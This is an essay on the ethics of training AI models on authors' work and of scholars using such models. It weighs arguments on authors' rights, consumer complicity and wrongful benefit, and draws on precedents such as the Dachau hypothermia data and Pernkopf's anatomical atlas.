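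Shoemaker considers a right that would cover only AI training, and calls it ad hoc unless public policy considerations support it. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting 2025) proposes such a right, which would let copyright holders license training and so share in the revenue. The paper justifies treating machines differently from people because machines process information much faster and more cheaply. That distinction isn't arbitrary if speed and cost change what happens to authors. Similarly, a neighbour may notice when someone comes home, but a network of cameras that records everyone's movements needs more justification, even if each camera sees only what a neighbour could.

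### McIntyre's search for a right against machines only

In a 2026 article, James McIntyre looked for a right that would restrict AI developers without restricting human readers. Bozenhard's reply sets out McIntyre's two arguments.

On one argument, authors have the patent-like control that Shoemaker fears. People could still learn from books, because their right to freedom of thought would usually outweigh the author's right. But a model has no freedom of thought, because it has no moral status, so nothing would outweigh the author's right against training. McIntyre himself doubts that authorship gives anyone such extensive control. Another problem is that people build models and think with them. A scholar who writes a program to find recurring metaphors in 500 novels is exercising her own freedom of thought, though the program has none. Anyone who defends the argument must explain why her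 freedom covers this program but a company's freedom doesn't cover its model. Perhaps the company is making a product rather than pursuing a thought, but then the model's moral status is irrelevant.

McIntyre prefers an analogy with art galleries. A gallery may welcome visitors and still forbid photography. Similarly, a website owner may admit human readers and block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. This restricts a way of copying without restricting learning.

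But the right belongs to the gallery. McIntyre thinks creators can sometimes negotiate protection with the owners of the places where their work appears. Bozenhard answers that only a few famous artists have enough influence to do this, since the others depend on galleries for exposure and legitimacy. Large platforms are even harder to bargain with. He gives the example of Meta, which trains AI on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007. In many countries Meta offers users no practical way to refuse, so artists there have to accept training or give up their audience on these platforms.

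Scholars who sign their rights over to a publisher are in a similar position. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* notes that whoever holds the transferred rights usually licenses the work and may owe the author nothing extra. The gallery argument is strangest when applied to a shadow library, where the person who can block crawlers is the one who posted the books without permission. At best, the argument shows that a developer who ignores a block wrongs the site's owner, who often isn't the author.

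### Can anyone answer for what a model learns?

Bozenhard proposes that creators have "inspirational responsibility", meaning that they must answer for how they use other people's work. Part of this responsibility is aesthetic. Readers praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey*, and may blame a writer of fan fiction who adds nothing of interest. The moral part concerns attribution, recognition and respect for other creators. It can extend even to reading, since one may ask someone why he is reading a book of misogynistic jokes. A model isn't a person and can't answer for what it learns. Bozenhard thinks this difference could justify restricting AI training but not human learning, because creative work depends on people taking responsibility for what they borrow.

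Bozenhard's difference is more promising than an appeal to intelligence because it at least concerns how people ought to treat each other. *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Adam Moore, who defends creators' rights in a new book and writes that AI systems don't understand what they generate. Even if he is right, a student who imitates a poet without understanding the poems hasn't stolen anything.

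However, a photocopier can't answer for what it copies either, so we hold the person using it responsible. Developers likewise choose what to collect and can give reasons for their choice. Bozenhard anticipates this objection and replies that responsibility may then be spread among too many people. That may be true of a single odd sentence in a model's output, but a company's managers can be asked to defend their decision to collect millions of books. The demands for attribution and respect therefore fall on the developers and on those who use the output, and the model's inability to answer for itself doesn't show that training wrongs authors. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right, if any, would follow from his proposal.

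### What authors stand to lose or gain

The most direct challenge to authors who object comes from Chappell, who asks what legitimate interest of theirs is at stake. In the Daily Nous exchange about *Ethics*, he applied this test to training on unpublished papers. He argued that confidentiality protects authors from losing priority and from having rough drafts damage their reputation. He thinks training threatens neither their priority nor their reputation, because any one document has a tiny, diffuse effect on the model.

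He also dismisses the charge of theft. A commenter called EuroAmerican quoted him as comparing "AI is theft" to the slogan "taxation is theft", on the grounds that redistributive taxation for the greater good is not a theft worth worrying about. EuroAmerican made the good reply that taxes are legitimate partly because elected governments control them, whereas a few private companies decide what to take for AI. If the greater good justifies using people's work without asking, it should also limit what companies may do with the result. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that models trained on publicly produced knowledge should not be available only to those who can pay, and compares them to public libraries.

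Goldstein and Salib also start from the public benefit. They hold that intellectual property exists to encourage new ideas, and that protection against training would do little to encourage them. They argue that people will keep buying human poems as long as AI writes bad ones, and that society will have no need to protect poets from AI once it writes good ones. They allow for an exception if AI could imitate any style but never invent one, because poets would then need an incentive to invent new styles. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes scholars who take the opposite view, that unrestricted training weakens people's motive to create good work. Both arguments are about how to get more good work in future, so neither settles what a company owes to a poet whose work it has already used.

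Goldstein and Salib observe that Anthropic's janitors and the parents of its engineers also made its models possible, yet fairness doesn't entitle them to a share of the profits. But the janitors agreed to work for a wage, while nobody asked poets for permission to train on their work. The parents are a better example because, like the poets, they weren't paid, though their children did choose where to work.

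Craig Warmke, a philosopher at Northern Illinois University, thinks scholars should be glad to have models learn from them, because if their writing gets something right, they should want it to shape the models' answers. Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* reports his bafflement at academics who would prefer "a $100 check" to influence over widely used models. Chappell agreed in the comments, adding that even someone who wishes language models didn't exist should prefer good ones to bad ones in the meantime.

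Others doubted that scholars would gain much. Andrew Richmond argued that a scholar's own text has a minuscule effect unless many people already discuss it. Keith Douglas expected models to misrepresent authors, but Chappell replied that people misrepresent him worse. Patrick Lin worried more about a company's power to tune its model never to mention research that its owner disliked. The researcher might never find out. David Wallace answered that nothing technical stops search engines from doing the same.

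A rough calculation supports Richmond. Suppose a model learns from ten trillion tokens and a scholar's article supplies 13,000 of them. If the developer divided $10 billion among authors in proportion to length, the scholar would get $13. An article on emigrant letters in Yiddish might have more influence than its length suggests, because it might be one of the few sources on its subject, but most articles would make no noticeable difference. But the combined contribution of all authors is enormous. Snow, in *Intellectual Property Won't Stop AI*, believes that companies are stealing something "more diffuse and more profound" than individual works. Authors may therefore have a stronger claim together than individually, though a collective claim is better suited to public funding or bargaining than to a price for each article.

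Warmke gives scholars a good reason to agree if a company asks to train AI on their work, but he doesn't show that the company may do so without asking. Someone who would gladly have given money to a charity can still object if the charity takes it without her permission.

### An article, a novel and a thesis

These arguments support some narrow claims but not a general charge of theft, because authors don't own everything that others can learn from their work. An author can object when a company uses her work, against her stated wishes, to build something that competes with her, or when it uses work she never made public.

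Scholars usually have less to complain about than artists. Many of them draw a salary from public money, publish so that others will use their work, and earn nothing directly from an article, so training costs them little income. Their main reward is credit. Goetze gives little weight to missing attribution because artists don't normally list their sources. Scholars must list theirs, so for them missing attribution may be the most serious complaint. Still, learning from a work doesn't in itself deprive its author of credit. A historian cites the people whose particular claims or words she uses, not everyone who influenced her prose. Scholars lose credit later, when someone repeats an idea from a model's answer without finding out whose it was.

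Bozenhard's paper, for example, has an open licence that lets anyone share and adapt it if they credit him. Because he has allowed this reuse, he has little ground for objecting to training itself, though he could object to a model that reproduced his passages without his name. *Don't train your model on my novel* also has an open licence, but it excludes commercial use, so a company could not treat it as permission to build a commercial product.

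A novelist who lives on her sales and has printed a refusal in her book has a stronger claim. The model may write fiction that competes with hers, although she doesn't own the ordinary English in her book and loses no readers when the model transcribes old letters. Her refusal is a reason to leave the book out, though one that can be outweighed. Chappell cites the tiny effect of each document against complaints about training, but here it counts in the novelist's favour, because if one novel adds almost nothing to the model, the company loses almost nothing by leaving it out. If most novelists refused, the loss would be considerable, and before training the company would have to pay them or show that the public benefit justified overriding them. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Google has stated that its opt-out applies only to the future and that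 it can't remove sites from models that have already used them.

The claim is strongest for an unpublished thesis. Suppose a doctoral student has sent hers to her examiners, and a copy ends up in a company's training data. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) lists, among creators' moral rights, the right to decide when a work is ready for the public. Comparing AI training to human learning doesn't weaken her claim, because a person who secretly read the thesis to learn from it would wrong her too. Goetze cites a similar example from Spiekermann and colleagues, who hold that secretly copying someone's notes is wrong, whatever good comes of it. Even Shoemaker accepts that repeating what someone said in confidence can wrong the speaker.

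Chappell would ask which of the thesis writer's interests is at risk when her thesis is a tiny part of trillions of tokens of training data. The model might reproduce an unusual passage, but her objection doesn't depend on that. People have a legitimate interest in deciding who sees their unfinished work, just as they do with their diaries, even if the reader soon forgets the contents. An author gives up much of that control when she publishes, so the novelist can't make the same objection.

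## When it is wrong to use something that was wrongly made

Suppose the doctoral student is right that a company wronged her by training a model on her unpublished thesis. Suppose the company also underpays the people who rate the model's answers. The historian did not make either decision.

A critic who thinks the scholar should not use the model has to connect her to the company's wrongs. Her use of the model as a customer might cause more of them. It might also make her complicit, meaning involved in someone else's wrong in a way that deserves blame. Or she might be blameless but owe something to the people who were wronged, because she would gain from what was done to them.

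### One subscriber in ten thousand

Most of the philosophical work on whether a single customer can cause harm is about chickens, but the reasoning applies to any product. Imagine an AI company that pays people badly to read disturbing text. Each time its subscriber count reaches another multiple of 10,000, it buys 10,000 more hours of this work. Almost every new subscriber changes nothing. But someone who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the next purchase, so the expected effect of subscribing is

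$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 10{,}000 \text{ hours} = 1 \text{ hour}.$$

The size of the batch does not change the average effect of a subscription. If the company reacted only to every millionth subscriber and then bought a million hours, each subscription would still add one hour on average.

Kagan (2011) points out in *Do I Make a Difference?* that whether a subscriber makes a difference depends on the final total, not on the order in which people joined. If the company ends the month with exactly 50,000 subscribers, any one of them could have prevented the last purchase by staying away. If it ends with 53,417, none of them could have, not even the 50,000th to join, because the next person would have taken that place. A subscriber's chance of making a difference is therefore the chance that the total is an exact multiple of 10,000, which is still 1 in 10,000 if every total is equally likely.

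This calculation alone doesn't make subscribing wrong. Kagan reaches his verdict on chickens by assuming that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the buyer enjoys eating it. The historian gains much more than the enjoyment of a meal, since the commercial model would save her 400 hours compared with a small model on her own computer. If the harm and the benefit can be weighed against each other, one expected hour of bad work might not outweigh those 400 hours. It is also unclear whether buying fewer hours would help the workers, who may have no better job available and would rather have higher pay than less work.

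### Supply chains with slack

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that the chance of triggering an effect is usually far smaller than Kagan supposes. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest cheaply. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that one more sale won't matter. By Kagan's reasoning, each sale would still lead, on average, to about one more shirt. Budolfson thinks slack at every stage of real supply chains absorbs one person's choice, as when meat past its sell-by date goes into pet food.

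Suppose instead that the AI company will buy another 10,000 hours of work only if it has more than 60,000 subscribers at the end of the month. It expects about 52,500, and its monthly totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 1,500. The chance that one subscription takes the total past 60,000 is then about one in a billion, and the expected effect is less than a twentieth of a second of work. If the threshold were 52,500, the chance would be about 1 in 3,800 and the expected effect more than two and a half hours. So Budolfson is right that the answer depends on how close the company is to changing its plans, but this can make a customer's expected effect larger as well as smaller.

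Kagan accepts that such knowledge changes the verdict. He imagines being given proof that his chicken will be the 67th sold that day at a shop that reorders after every 25. He concludes that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would then have no objection to his buying it. He disagrees with Budolfson about how often buyers know anything like this.

They seldom do, according to the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman (2018) in *Against Inefficacy Objections*. McMullen and Halteman point out that a shop's stock may have to run down before it reorders, but this slack only adds another threshold, and a customer doesn't know how far away it is. Or the shop may waste the same amount however much it sells, so a customer can't infer anything about the next order from the waste. They add that competition keeps waste low. Farmers' profit margins are so thin that when demand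 falls, the weakest farms lose their contracts or close, usually within six months to a year.

Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, sides with Budolfson and adds another problem. A company that reacts to a fall in sales need not cut production by the same amount. It may advertise more or look for new markets. Her example is Tyson Foods, which produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in 2013. If Tyson cut production only when a month's sales fell 5% below its forecast, the shortfall would have to reach about 8 million chickens, which is very unlikely.

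McMullen and Halteman's reply works less well for AI than for chickens. A company that builds data centres with investors' money, to meet demand it expects in several years, can keep operating at prices that would ruin a farmer. But AI subscribers usually buy from the company itself rather than through a grocer or wholesaler, so the company can count its customers exactly. One subscription probably has a smaller expected effect on future data work than the average, but nobody outside the company has the figures to say how much smaller. The subscription has no effect on the taking of the thesis, because the company had already taken it.

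Some writers argue that individuals have a reason to act because they influence other people. Nefsky imagines Beyoncé buying fair trade coffee and thousands of fans copying her. If influence were the only reason to buy it, Beyoncé would have a reason and most of her fans would not, so she would be getting them to do something pointless. Her influence is worth using only if the fans have some other reason to buy the coffee.

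Nefsky's solution is that people can contribute to a result without making a difference to it. If enough people stopped buying factory-farmed meat, the industry would have to change, and each person who stops does part of what that change requires. She admits that it is hard to explain how this counts as progress if the result would be the same without it. Her view is most convincing when a large enough group might act. Chappell makes a related point in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), arguing that the best reasons for thinking one person's restraint is useless apply equally to a group's. If a company would change only after losing a million customers, and only 5,000 scholars would ever join a boycott, then the boycott is useless too. A scholar does something useful by joining a campaign that might succeed, but probably not by quietly canceling an account.

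### Taking part in someone else's wrong

People can share responsibility for a wrong that would have happened without them. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses the Allied airmen who firebombed Dresden. No single crew made much difference to the destruction, but each meant to do its part in the raid. Kutz argues that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong that people commit together is accountable for what the others do.

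The historian does not seem to take part in this sense. She intends only to have some letters transcribed, and would be glad to hear that the company had raised its underpaid workers' wages. Kutz's principle applies much better to the managers who planned the rating work than to their customers.

He also thinks that people can have symbolic reasons to distance themselves from a harm, but Nefsky quotes him doubting that morality could demand self-sacrifice that has no effect on the outcome. She also objects using the example of Ben, who orders chicken because he likes it and correctly believes that his order won't affect any animal. He cares about animals and would order something else if it helped them. Ordering the chicken doesn't express contempt for chickens unless there is already some other reason not to eat it or society has given the act that meaning. Similarly, a historian who uses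 a model and criticises its maker in her preface doesn't obviously endorse the maker.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require less than a shared intention for complicity. Their later précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Someone whose involvement has no causal role, such as a person who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past, is less than complicit.

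They use the word more broadly than most people do, since they think someone can be complicit without being to blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame for it. Mellema (2016) holds in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy. On either view, the teller doesn't deserve the blame that a willing helper does.

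Lepora and Goodin list the factors that increase or reduce blame. Reagle's summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula, which in shorter symbols is

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S).$$

$R$ is the helper's responsibility, which depends on whether she acts voluntarily, knows she is contributing, and knows that what she contributes to is wrong. $B$ is how bad the main wrong is. $C$ is the size of her contribution, which is greater if the wrong could not have happened without her, if she acts close to it in the chain of causes, if she can't reverse what she did, or if she helped to plan it. $S$ is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The formula covers only people who contribute to the wrong.

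Nobody can measure these quantities, but multiplying them is still informative. The teller's $R$ is zero, so she bears no blame, however bad the robbery was. The historian's $S$ is zero and her $R$ is fairly high once she has read about the company's conduct, so her blame depends almost entirely on $C$. The misuse of the thesis was over before she opened the program, so she can't have contributed to it and isn't complicit in it, even though it may be the worst thing the company did.

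Someone might compare the historian to a person who buys a stolen bicycle. Thieves steal because they expect to find buyers, and AI companies collected books because they expected to find customers. Buying a stolen bicycle helps make the next theft worthwhile and keeps the bicycle from its owner, but it doesn't cause the theft that has already happened. The historian isn't keeping the thesis from anyone, so by paying she can contribute only to the company's present and future wrongs.

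Her contribution to those is small, but a contribution can count even if it makes no difference. Lepora and Goodin describe a back-up assassin who would have fired if the first had missed. He wasn't needed, but he still contributed to the murder, because it could have happened in a way that required him. Similarly, a company with 50,000 subscribers may not need any particular one, but it relies on having enough of them.

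Budolfson thinks slack also weakens complaints about complicity, because a supermarket shopper hasn't benefited a factory farm if her purchase doesn't change what the farm earns. A subscriber who pays an AI company directly can't make this reply, because her money certainly reaches the company, even if it doesn't change what the company does.

A paying customer of a company that goes on wronging its workers contributes slightly to the wrong. Paying may still be the right thing to do. Lepora and Goodin consider aid agencies that must supply a warlord to feed the hungry, and say that someone who chooses the lesser evil should still admit that it is an evil. Getting a family's letters transcribed is a much weaker excuse than feeding the hungry, but the customer also contributes much less to the wrong than the aid agency does.

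### Can a university stay out of it?

The fullest discussion of these arguments in a university setting is de Fine Licht's *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025). He concludes that a single university has only weak moral reasons to ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI, though he notes that over 27% of top-tier US research universities already discourage it.

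He argues first that a single university makes no real difference. Companies train their models for the whole world and would continue if one university's students stopped using them. A ban might not even reduce use, because students could use the tools secretly. He grants that a famous university such as MIT or Harvard might influence others, and that universities acting together could put pressure on AI companies, which want them as clients and hire their graduates. He concludes that universities plausibly have a duty to work against exploitation, though not by banning the tools.

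De Fine Licht says most about climate change, where small contributions are harder to dismiss. Derek Parfit imagined a group of torturers who each flip a switch that adds too little pain for the victim to notice, but who together cause agony. Kagan argues that this can't happen exactly as described. If the victim says he feels no pain when all the switches are off and says he does when a thousand are on, his answer must change at some particular switch, and whoever flipped it made a noticeable difference. De Fine Licht replies that, whatever one thinks of such cases, a single university's AI use adds practically nothing to the risk of climate change.

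His reply relies too much on that use being a small share of the total. A millionth of the harm in a disaster that kills ten million people is still ten deaths. To show that a university's emissions don't matter, he would have to estimate the harm they do, not compare them with everyone else's. He also suggests that universities pay to offset their emissions and choose efficient suppliers, which makes sense only if the emissions matter at least a little. The historian's own electricity use raises the same question on a much smaller scale, and the answer again depends on measurements.

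He then considers whether a university should refuse to participate in wrongdoing even if its refusal would have no effect. He answers that exploitation isn't essential to AI, since companies could pay fair wages. He also thinks that a tool built on an open model is further from the original wrong, which on some theories reduces the moral taint. His main argument is that making the computers and servers universities rely on also often involves exploited workers and polluted land. If taking part in such things were reason enough to ban AI, universities would have to give up computers as well, which he regards as absurd.

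This argument doesn't by itself show that a scholar's own use is permissible. It is about policies for students, and de Fine Licht explicitly leaves aside whether the students themselves act wrongly. His point about making no difference does carry over, because if a whole university can't change how companies train their models, one historian certainly can't. But he also worries that a ban would lead poorer students to use unvetted tools in secret and put all students at a disadvantage compared with those elsewhere. These worries don't apply to a historian who decides not to use a model herself, because she isn't banning anyone else from using it, and hiring a translator instead deprives no student of an education.

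The comparison with computers holds only in part. A university can hardly operate without computers, whereas the historian could transcribe by hand or use the small model. If people should avoid contributing to wrongs when they have a reasonable alternative, she may use her laptop but still has a reason not to use her subscription. De Fine Licht's argument refutes an absolute ban on contributing to any wrong, but contributing could still be a pro tanto reason against using a tool, and a stronger one when the alternative is nearly as good.

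### Using a model and empowering an industry

Bowman objects to empowering the AI industry, which he believes takes power from workers and uses it to do harm. He does not object to every use of a model, and he doubts that using one, or even subscribing, empowers the industry. He says that investors and lenders keep the industry going and that most subscriptions seem to cost the companies more than they bring in. He thinks the industry would be just as powerful if everyone boycotted it.

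That is hard to believe, because investors put money into AI companies in the expectation of customers, and a product that nobody used would soon lose its investors. Bowman concedes part of this in an addendum, where he calls it a "pretty compelling argument" that usage figures may encourage further investment. The concession matters most for free accounts. A free user costs the company a little money, which Bowman counts as a small bonus, but also raises the usage figures that the company can show to investors.

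In practice he largely refuses to pay for AI, though he has spent $10 on experiments. He uses some commercial models that he can get free through his university, partly to understand and teach about them, and has no qualms about models that run on local machines. His distinction is most useful when applied to what scholars say about the tools. The historian might help the company more by announcing that AI had read 6,000 pages of Yiddish without a mistake than by paying it $60, while publishing the error rate would let her readers judge the product for themselves.

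A blunter principle is that nobody should knowingly do business with a company that steals. If training on books without permission is theft, which is true of some books at best, this principle would rule out most AI subscriptions. It would also rule out doing business with the many other large companies that have at some time underpaid their staff or overcharged their customers. Someone could accept this and say that almost everyone acts wrongly when they shop or use a bank, and that critics are still right to object to each case. De Fine Licht would instead conclude that the principle is false.

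The better response is to ask how much a given purchase contributes. McMullen and Halteman apply this question to the complaint that even a vegan supports factory farms by paying a phone bill, because the phone company's employees buy chicken. They estimate that a $100 phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs. Spending the $100 on chicken is thousands of times worse. A principle that condemns both purchases can't help someone choose between them, or between two AI companies.

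The principle also doesn't settle whether someone who runs a free open-weight model is doing business with its developer. She pays nothing and agrees to no contract beyond the licence. If she still owes anything to the people the developer wronged, it must be because she benefits from that wrong.

### Gains that come from a wrong

A wrongful benefit is a gain that exists because someone was wronged, whether or not the person who gains took part. Nefsky doubts that accepting such a gain is wrong in itself. She borrows a case from Christian Barry and David Wiens in which Bill escapes a terrorist's bomb by running into a café, where he meets Susan. The two start a very profitable business. They would not have met without the bombing, but they do nothing wrong by going into business.

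Bill and Susan's luck is only an accidental result of the bombing, so Nefsky also considers a case with a closer connection to the wrong. A treatment that came from Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners saves Beth's life. Nefsky thinks that Beth does nothing wrong by accepting it, and suggests that people who feel something is amiss may be worried that a willingness to use such results could encourage future researchers to break ethical codes. That would be an objection to causing more harm, not to benefiting from past harm.

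Another of her cases resembles using an open-weight model. A vegetarian looking after her aunt's house finds leftover chicken that will spoil before the aunt returns. Eating it would not affect any farm, and the money has already been spent. Similarly, if a colleague has a copy of an open-weight model on an office computer, the historian can use it without paying anyone or adding to the download count. Someone who thinks the historian should still refuse must believe either that the benefit itself is tainted or that she might get into the habit and later pay for a commercial model.

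But even if it is permissible to accept a benefit, it may be wrong to keep all of it. The philosopher Daniel Butt has argued that innocent people who benefit from an injustice can owe compensation to its victims when the wrongdoer doesn't pay. He reasons that someone who sincerely condemns an injustice can't be content to profit from it while the victims go without. This is a duty to repair the wrong rather than abstain from the benefit, and it suits the thesis writer better. She gains nothing if a stranger transcribes letters by hand, but she might gain from a payment, a correction or public support for her complaint.

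Barry and Wiens designed the bombing case as an objection to this kind of view. It seems odd to say that Bill and Susan owe the injured a share of their profits beyond what any rich bystander might owe. One reply is that they earned their profits through their own work and took nothing from the victims. But an AI company built its product partly from what it took, and it may charge less because it underpaid its workers. People who use the product are therefore more closely connected to the victims than Bill and Susan are.

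People can owe repair without being much to blame. Erin Kelly argues in *Reparative justice* (2018) that when the burdens of repair are lighter than criminal punishment, weaker notions of fault can justify them. She sees this as a fitting response to wrongs that many people commit together. Butt's claim goes further, because his innocent beneficiaries are not at fault at all, but both writers hold that people who haven't done enough to deserve punishment can still owe something.

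The debt might be very small, because the historian's wrongful benefit is only the difference between what she got and what she would have got if the company had behaved well. If fair wages for the raters would have raised her bill from $60 to $63, she gained $3 from their low pay. If the model would read Yiddish handwriting just as well without the thesis and the pirated novels, she gained nothing from the company taking them. She usually can't find out these amounts, and she couldn't send $3 to workers whose names she doesn't know. The company, which gained far more and has the records, should pay first. She can reasonably support the victims' claims, for example by signing a demand for fair wages or backing a scheme to compensate authors.

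### Four ways of getting access

The historian might use a free account, pay for a subscription, use her university's licence, or run an open-weight model on her own computer. The arguments apply differently to each. The entries below assume that the company did wrong in building its model and still underpays its workers.

| Access | Effect on future wrongs | Complicity | Wrongful benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
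| Free account | Little, and in uncertain direction: she costs money but adds to the user count | No payment, but a small contribution if the company trains on her prompts | Yes, if the wrongs made the tool better or kept it free |
| Paid subscription | Small and hard to estimate | Small but direct, because her money goes to the company | Yes, if the wrongs made the tool better or cheaper |
| University licence | Almost none from one person's use, more from the decision to buy or renew | Mostly the university's, and hers if she helped to choose it | Shared between her and the university |
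| Open-weight model run locally | Close to none, apart from a download that the developer may count | Very little, since she sends neither money nor prompts | Yes, if the wrongs made the model better |

A free account is cleaner than a paid one in that it gives the company no money, but it may still give the company training material. If the company trains its next model on her prompts, the historian gives it 6,000 pages of rare handwriting and perhaps her corrections as well. That might be a more valuable contribution than $60, and she would be making it to her correspondents' detriment. If the free account keeps everything and the paid one deletes it, her duties to the correspondents favour paying.

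When a university buys the licence, a scholar's part in the wrong may depend more on her committee work than on her own use of the tool. If the university pays a fixed annual fee, her transcriptions add nothing to the company's income until the contract comes up for renewal, when the university may look at how many people used the tool. If she sits on the library committee, she can ask how the company treats its data workers and vote for a better supplier. De Fine Licht thinks that universities may have stricter responsibilities than other customers because AI companies depend on them for talent. He also admits that many universities fall short, both in how they buy licences and in how they press for better practices.

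An open-weight model is the best choice for avoiding future harm and complicity, but it is no better than the others for avoiding wrongful benefit. De Fine Licht remarks that such tools are further from the original wrong. This is true of the user's contribution to the wrong, but the distance doesn't reduce what the user gains. A free model can also serve its developer's business, since a company may release one to attract programmers to its paid services. In that case, a scholar who recommends the model to her whole field helps the company more than one who only runs it.

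If the historian used the small local model, she would have to do 400 more hours of correction. The company's treatment of its workers is a reason to accept some extra work, but her subscription contributes so little to that treatment that 400 hours seems too much to demand. If the local model were nearly as good, that reason would be enough to choose it. If she does subscribe, she could use one of the hours she saves to write to her university's purchasing office about the raters' pay.

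## How scholars have treated tainted data, looted objects and pirated papers

Long before language models, scholars had to decide what to do with useful things that came from other people's wrongs. Doctors cited experiments on concentration camp prisoners, archaeologists studied looted tablets, and researchers downloaded pirated papers. Their decisions are instructive because they had something to lose and had to give reasons. But a profession can accept a practice for a long time and be wrong. Surgeons relied on an anatomical atlas for decades before most of them asked whose bodies it showed. Scholars' reasons are therefore more useful than their verdicts, since anyone can check whether a reason that was good in one case also holds in another.

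### The freezing experiments at Dachau

In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp put prisoners in ice water until they lost consciousness, to learn how fast people cool and how to rewarm them. Many of the prisoners died. According to The Conversation's *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?*, scientists from the 1950s to the 1980s cited the data without indicating what it was.

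Researchers who study hypothermia can't cool volunteers until they are close to death. John Hayward, a hypothermia researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, didn't want to use data from the Nazi experiments at Dachau but said that "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world". The blog post *Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?* (2012) takes this quotation from Kristine Moe's 1984 article of the same title in the Hastings Center Report. Moe consulted medical journalists, ethicists, Holocaust scholars and others. Some wanted to exclude all data from unethical research, some would print it with a disclaimer, and some wanted no policy. She proposed that scientists use Nazi data only if it is clearly valid, if there is no other source, and if they acknowledge the horror that produced it.

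Six years later the surgeon Berger (1990) reviewed the Dachau experiments in *Nazi Science* and found critical shortcomings in their scientific content and credibility. If he was right, the data fail Moe's first condition, and nobody has to decide whether good data from murdered people would be usable. An article in The Conversation warns against relying on this argument, because a wicked experimenter may still design a study well, and it treats some of the hypothermia data as sound enough to use. Berger's detailed review is better evidence about these particular experiments, but a ban that rests on bad science would not cover a Nazi experiment that was done well.

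Berger's review appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine, which had opposed publishing the results of Nazi experiments. A letter to the editor, *Nazi science* (1991), complained that the journal had printed the data it meant to ban. The complaint is too strict, since a critic can hardly show that figures are unreliable without discussing them. But it shows that refusing to rely on data and refusing to print it are different policies with different purposes. Someone may refuse to print it out of respect for the dead, much as people spend more on a funeral than they need to.

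The dispute produced no general rule. Czech (2021), in *From scientific exploitation to individual memorialization*, describes a growing consensus since the late 1980s that research on human tissue from the Nazi era is inadmissible and that institutions should bury such specimens. What to do with the data remains unresolved. The difference makes sense because an institution that can bury tissue has no equivalent way to remove data, such as cooling rates, that people already know.

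### An atlas and a nerve operation

Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi who became dean of the Vienna medical school, produced an atlas of anatomy whose painted plates many surgeons consider the best ever made. *Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy* (Yee, Zubovic et al., 2019) recounts what the University of Vienna found when it investigated the atlas in the late 1990s. Between 1938 and 1945, the university's anatomy institute received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people. More than half of the executions in Vienna were for political reasons. Of the atlas's 791 illustrations, 41 definitely show these executed people. The origin of about 350 others from the Nazi years is unclear. The rest date from before 1938 or after 1945, but the later ones may also show executed people, because the institute kept many of the bodies for several years after the war.

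The publisher stopped printing the atlas in 1994. According to *Body of evidence*, an account of the atlas's use in a seminar for medical students, the university wrote to libraries in 1997 and left them to decide whether and how readers should use it. Most medical libraries moved it to their special collections and added a historical note, but second-hand copies still circulate without the note.

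Yee and his colleagues also describe an operation on a 50-year-old woman who rated the nerve pain in her knee nine out of ten and would have considered losing the leg. Her surgeon, Susan Mackinnon, could not find the nerve. No colleague had more experience with it, and the ordinary atlases weren't detailed enough. Yee emailed her the relevant Pernkopf plates, she finished the operation, and the patient was free of pain for the first time in many years.

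Mackinnon and Yee had asked for advice about the atlas from Joseph Polak, a rabbinical judge who survived two concentration camps as a child. His answer is part of his Vienna Protocol, which is mainly about the discovery of victims' remains (Polak, 2017, in *How to Deal with Holocaust Era Human Remains*). Jewish law forbids people to benefit from a corpse, and Polak thinks this would normally rule out using the drawings. But saving a life overrides almost every prohibition, so most authorities would certainly allow surgeons to use them for that purpose, and some would allow them in medical teaching too. Polak adds that whoever uses the drawings must make known exactly what they are, a condition he takes from an earlier rabbi's ruling on sacks of earth that held the remains of Jewish martyrs. That rabbi wanted a massive monument over the grave, explaining what lay in it.

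The ruling fits the operation only loosely, since the woman's leg may have been at stake but not her life. It is also unclear whom Polak can speak for. Hildebrandt (2025), in *The history of the Vienna Protocol*, calls the protocol unique among such recommendations in representing the people whom the Nazis persecuted. Yet only eight of the 1,377 executed people were Jewish. Asking one group of victims is much better than asking nobody, but the families of executed resistance fighters might have given a different answer.

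Two surveys suggest that such conditions matter a great deal to surgeons. *Nerve Surgeons' Assessment of the Role of Eduard Pernkopf's Atlas* (Yee, Coombs and colleagues, 2019) collected 182 responses, mostly from a society of nerve surgeons and a surgical teaching website. Only 13% of respondents were using the atlas. After reading its history, 69% were comfortable using it, and this rose to about 93% when the survey proposed conditions for ethical use. Surgeons of the mouth and jaw were more reluctant. In *Oral and maxillofacial surgeons' assessment of the role of Pernkopf's atlas* (2021), with 181 responses, 42% were comfortable at first and about 85% after reading four conditions involving disclosure, religious and ethical considerations, and remembrance.

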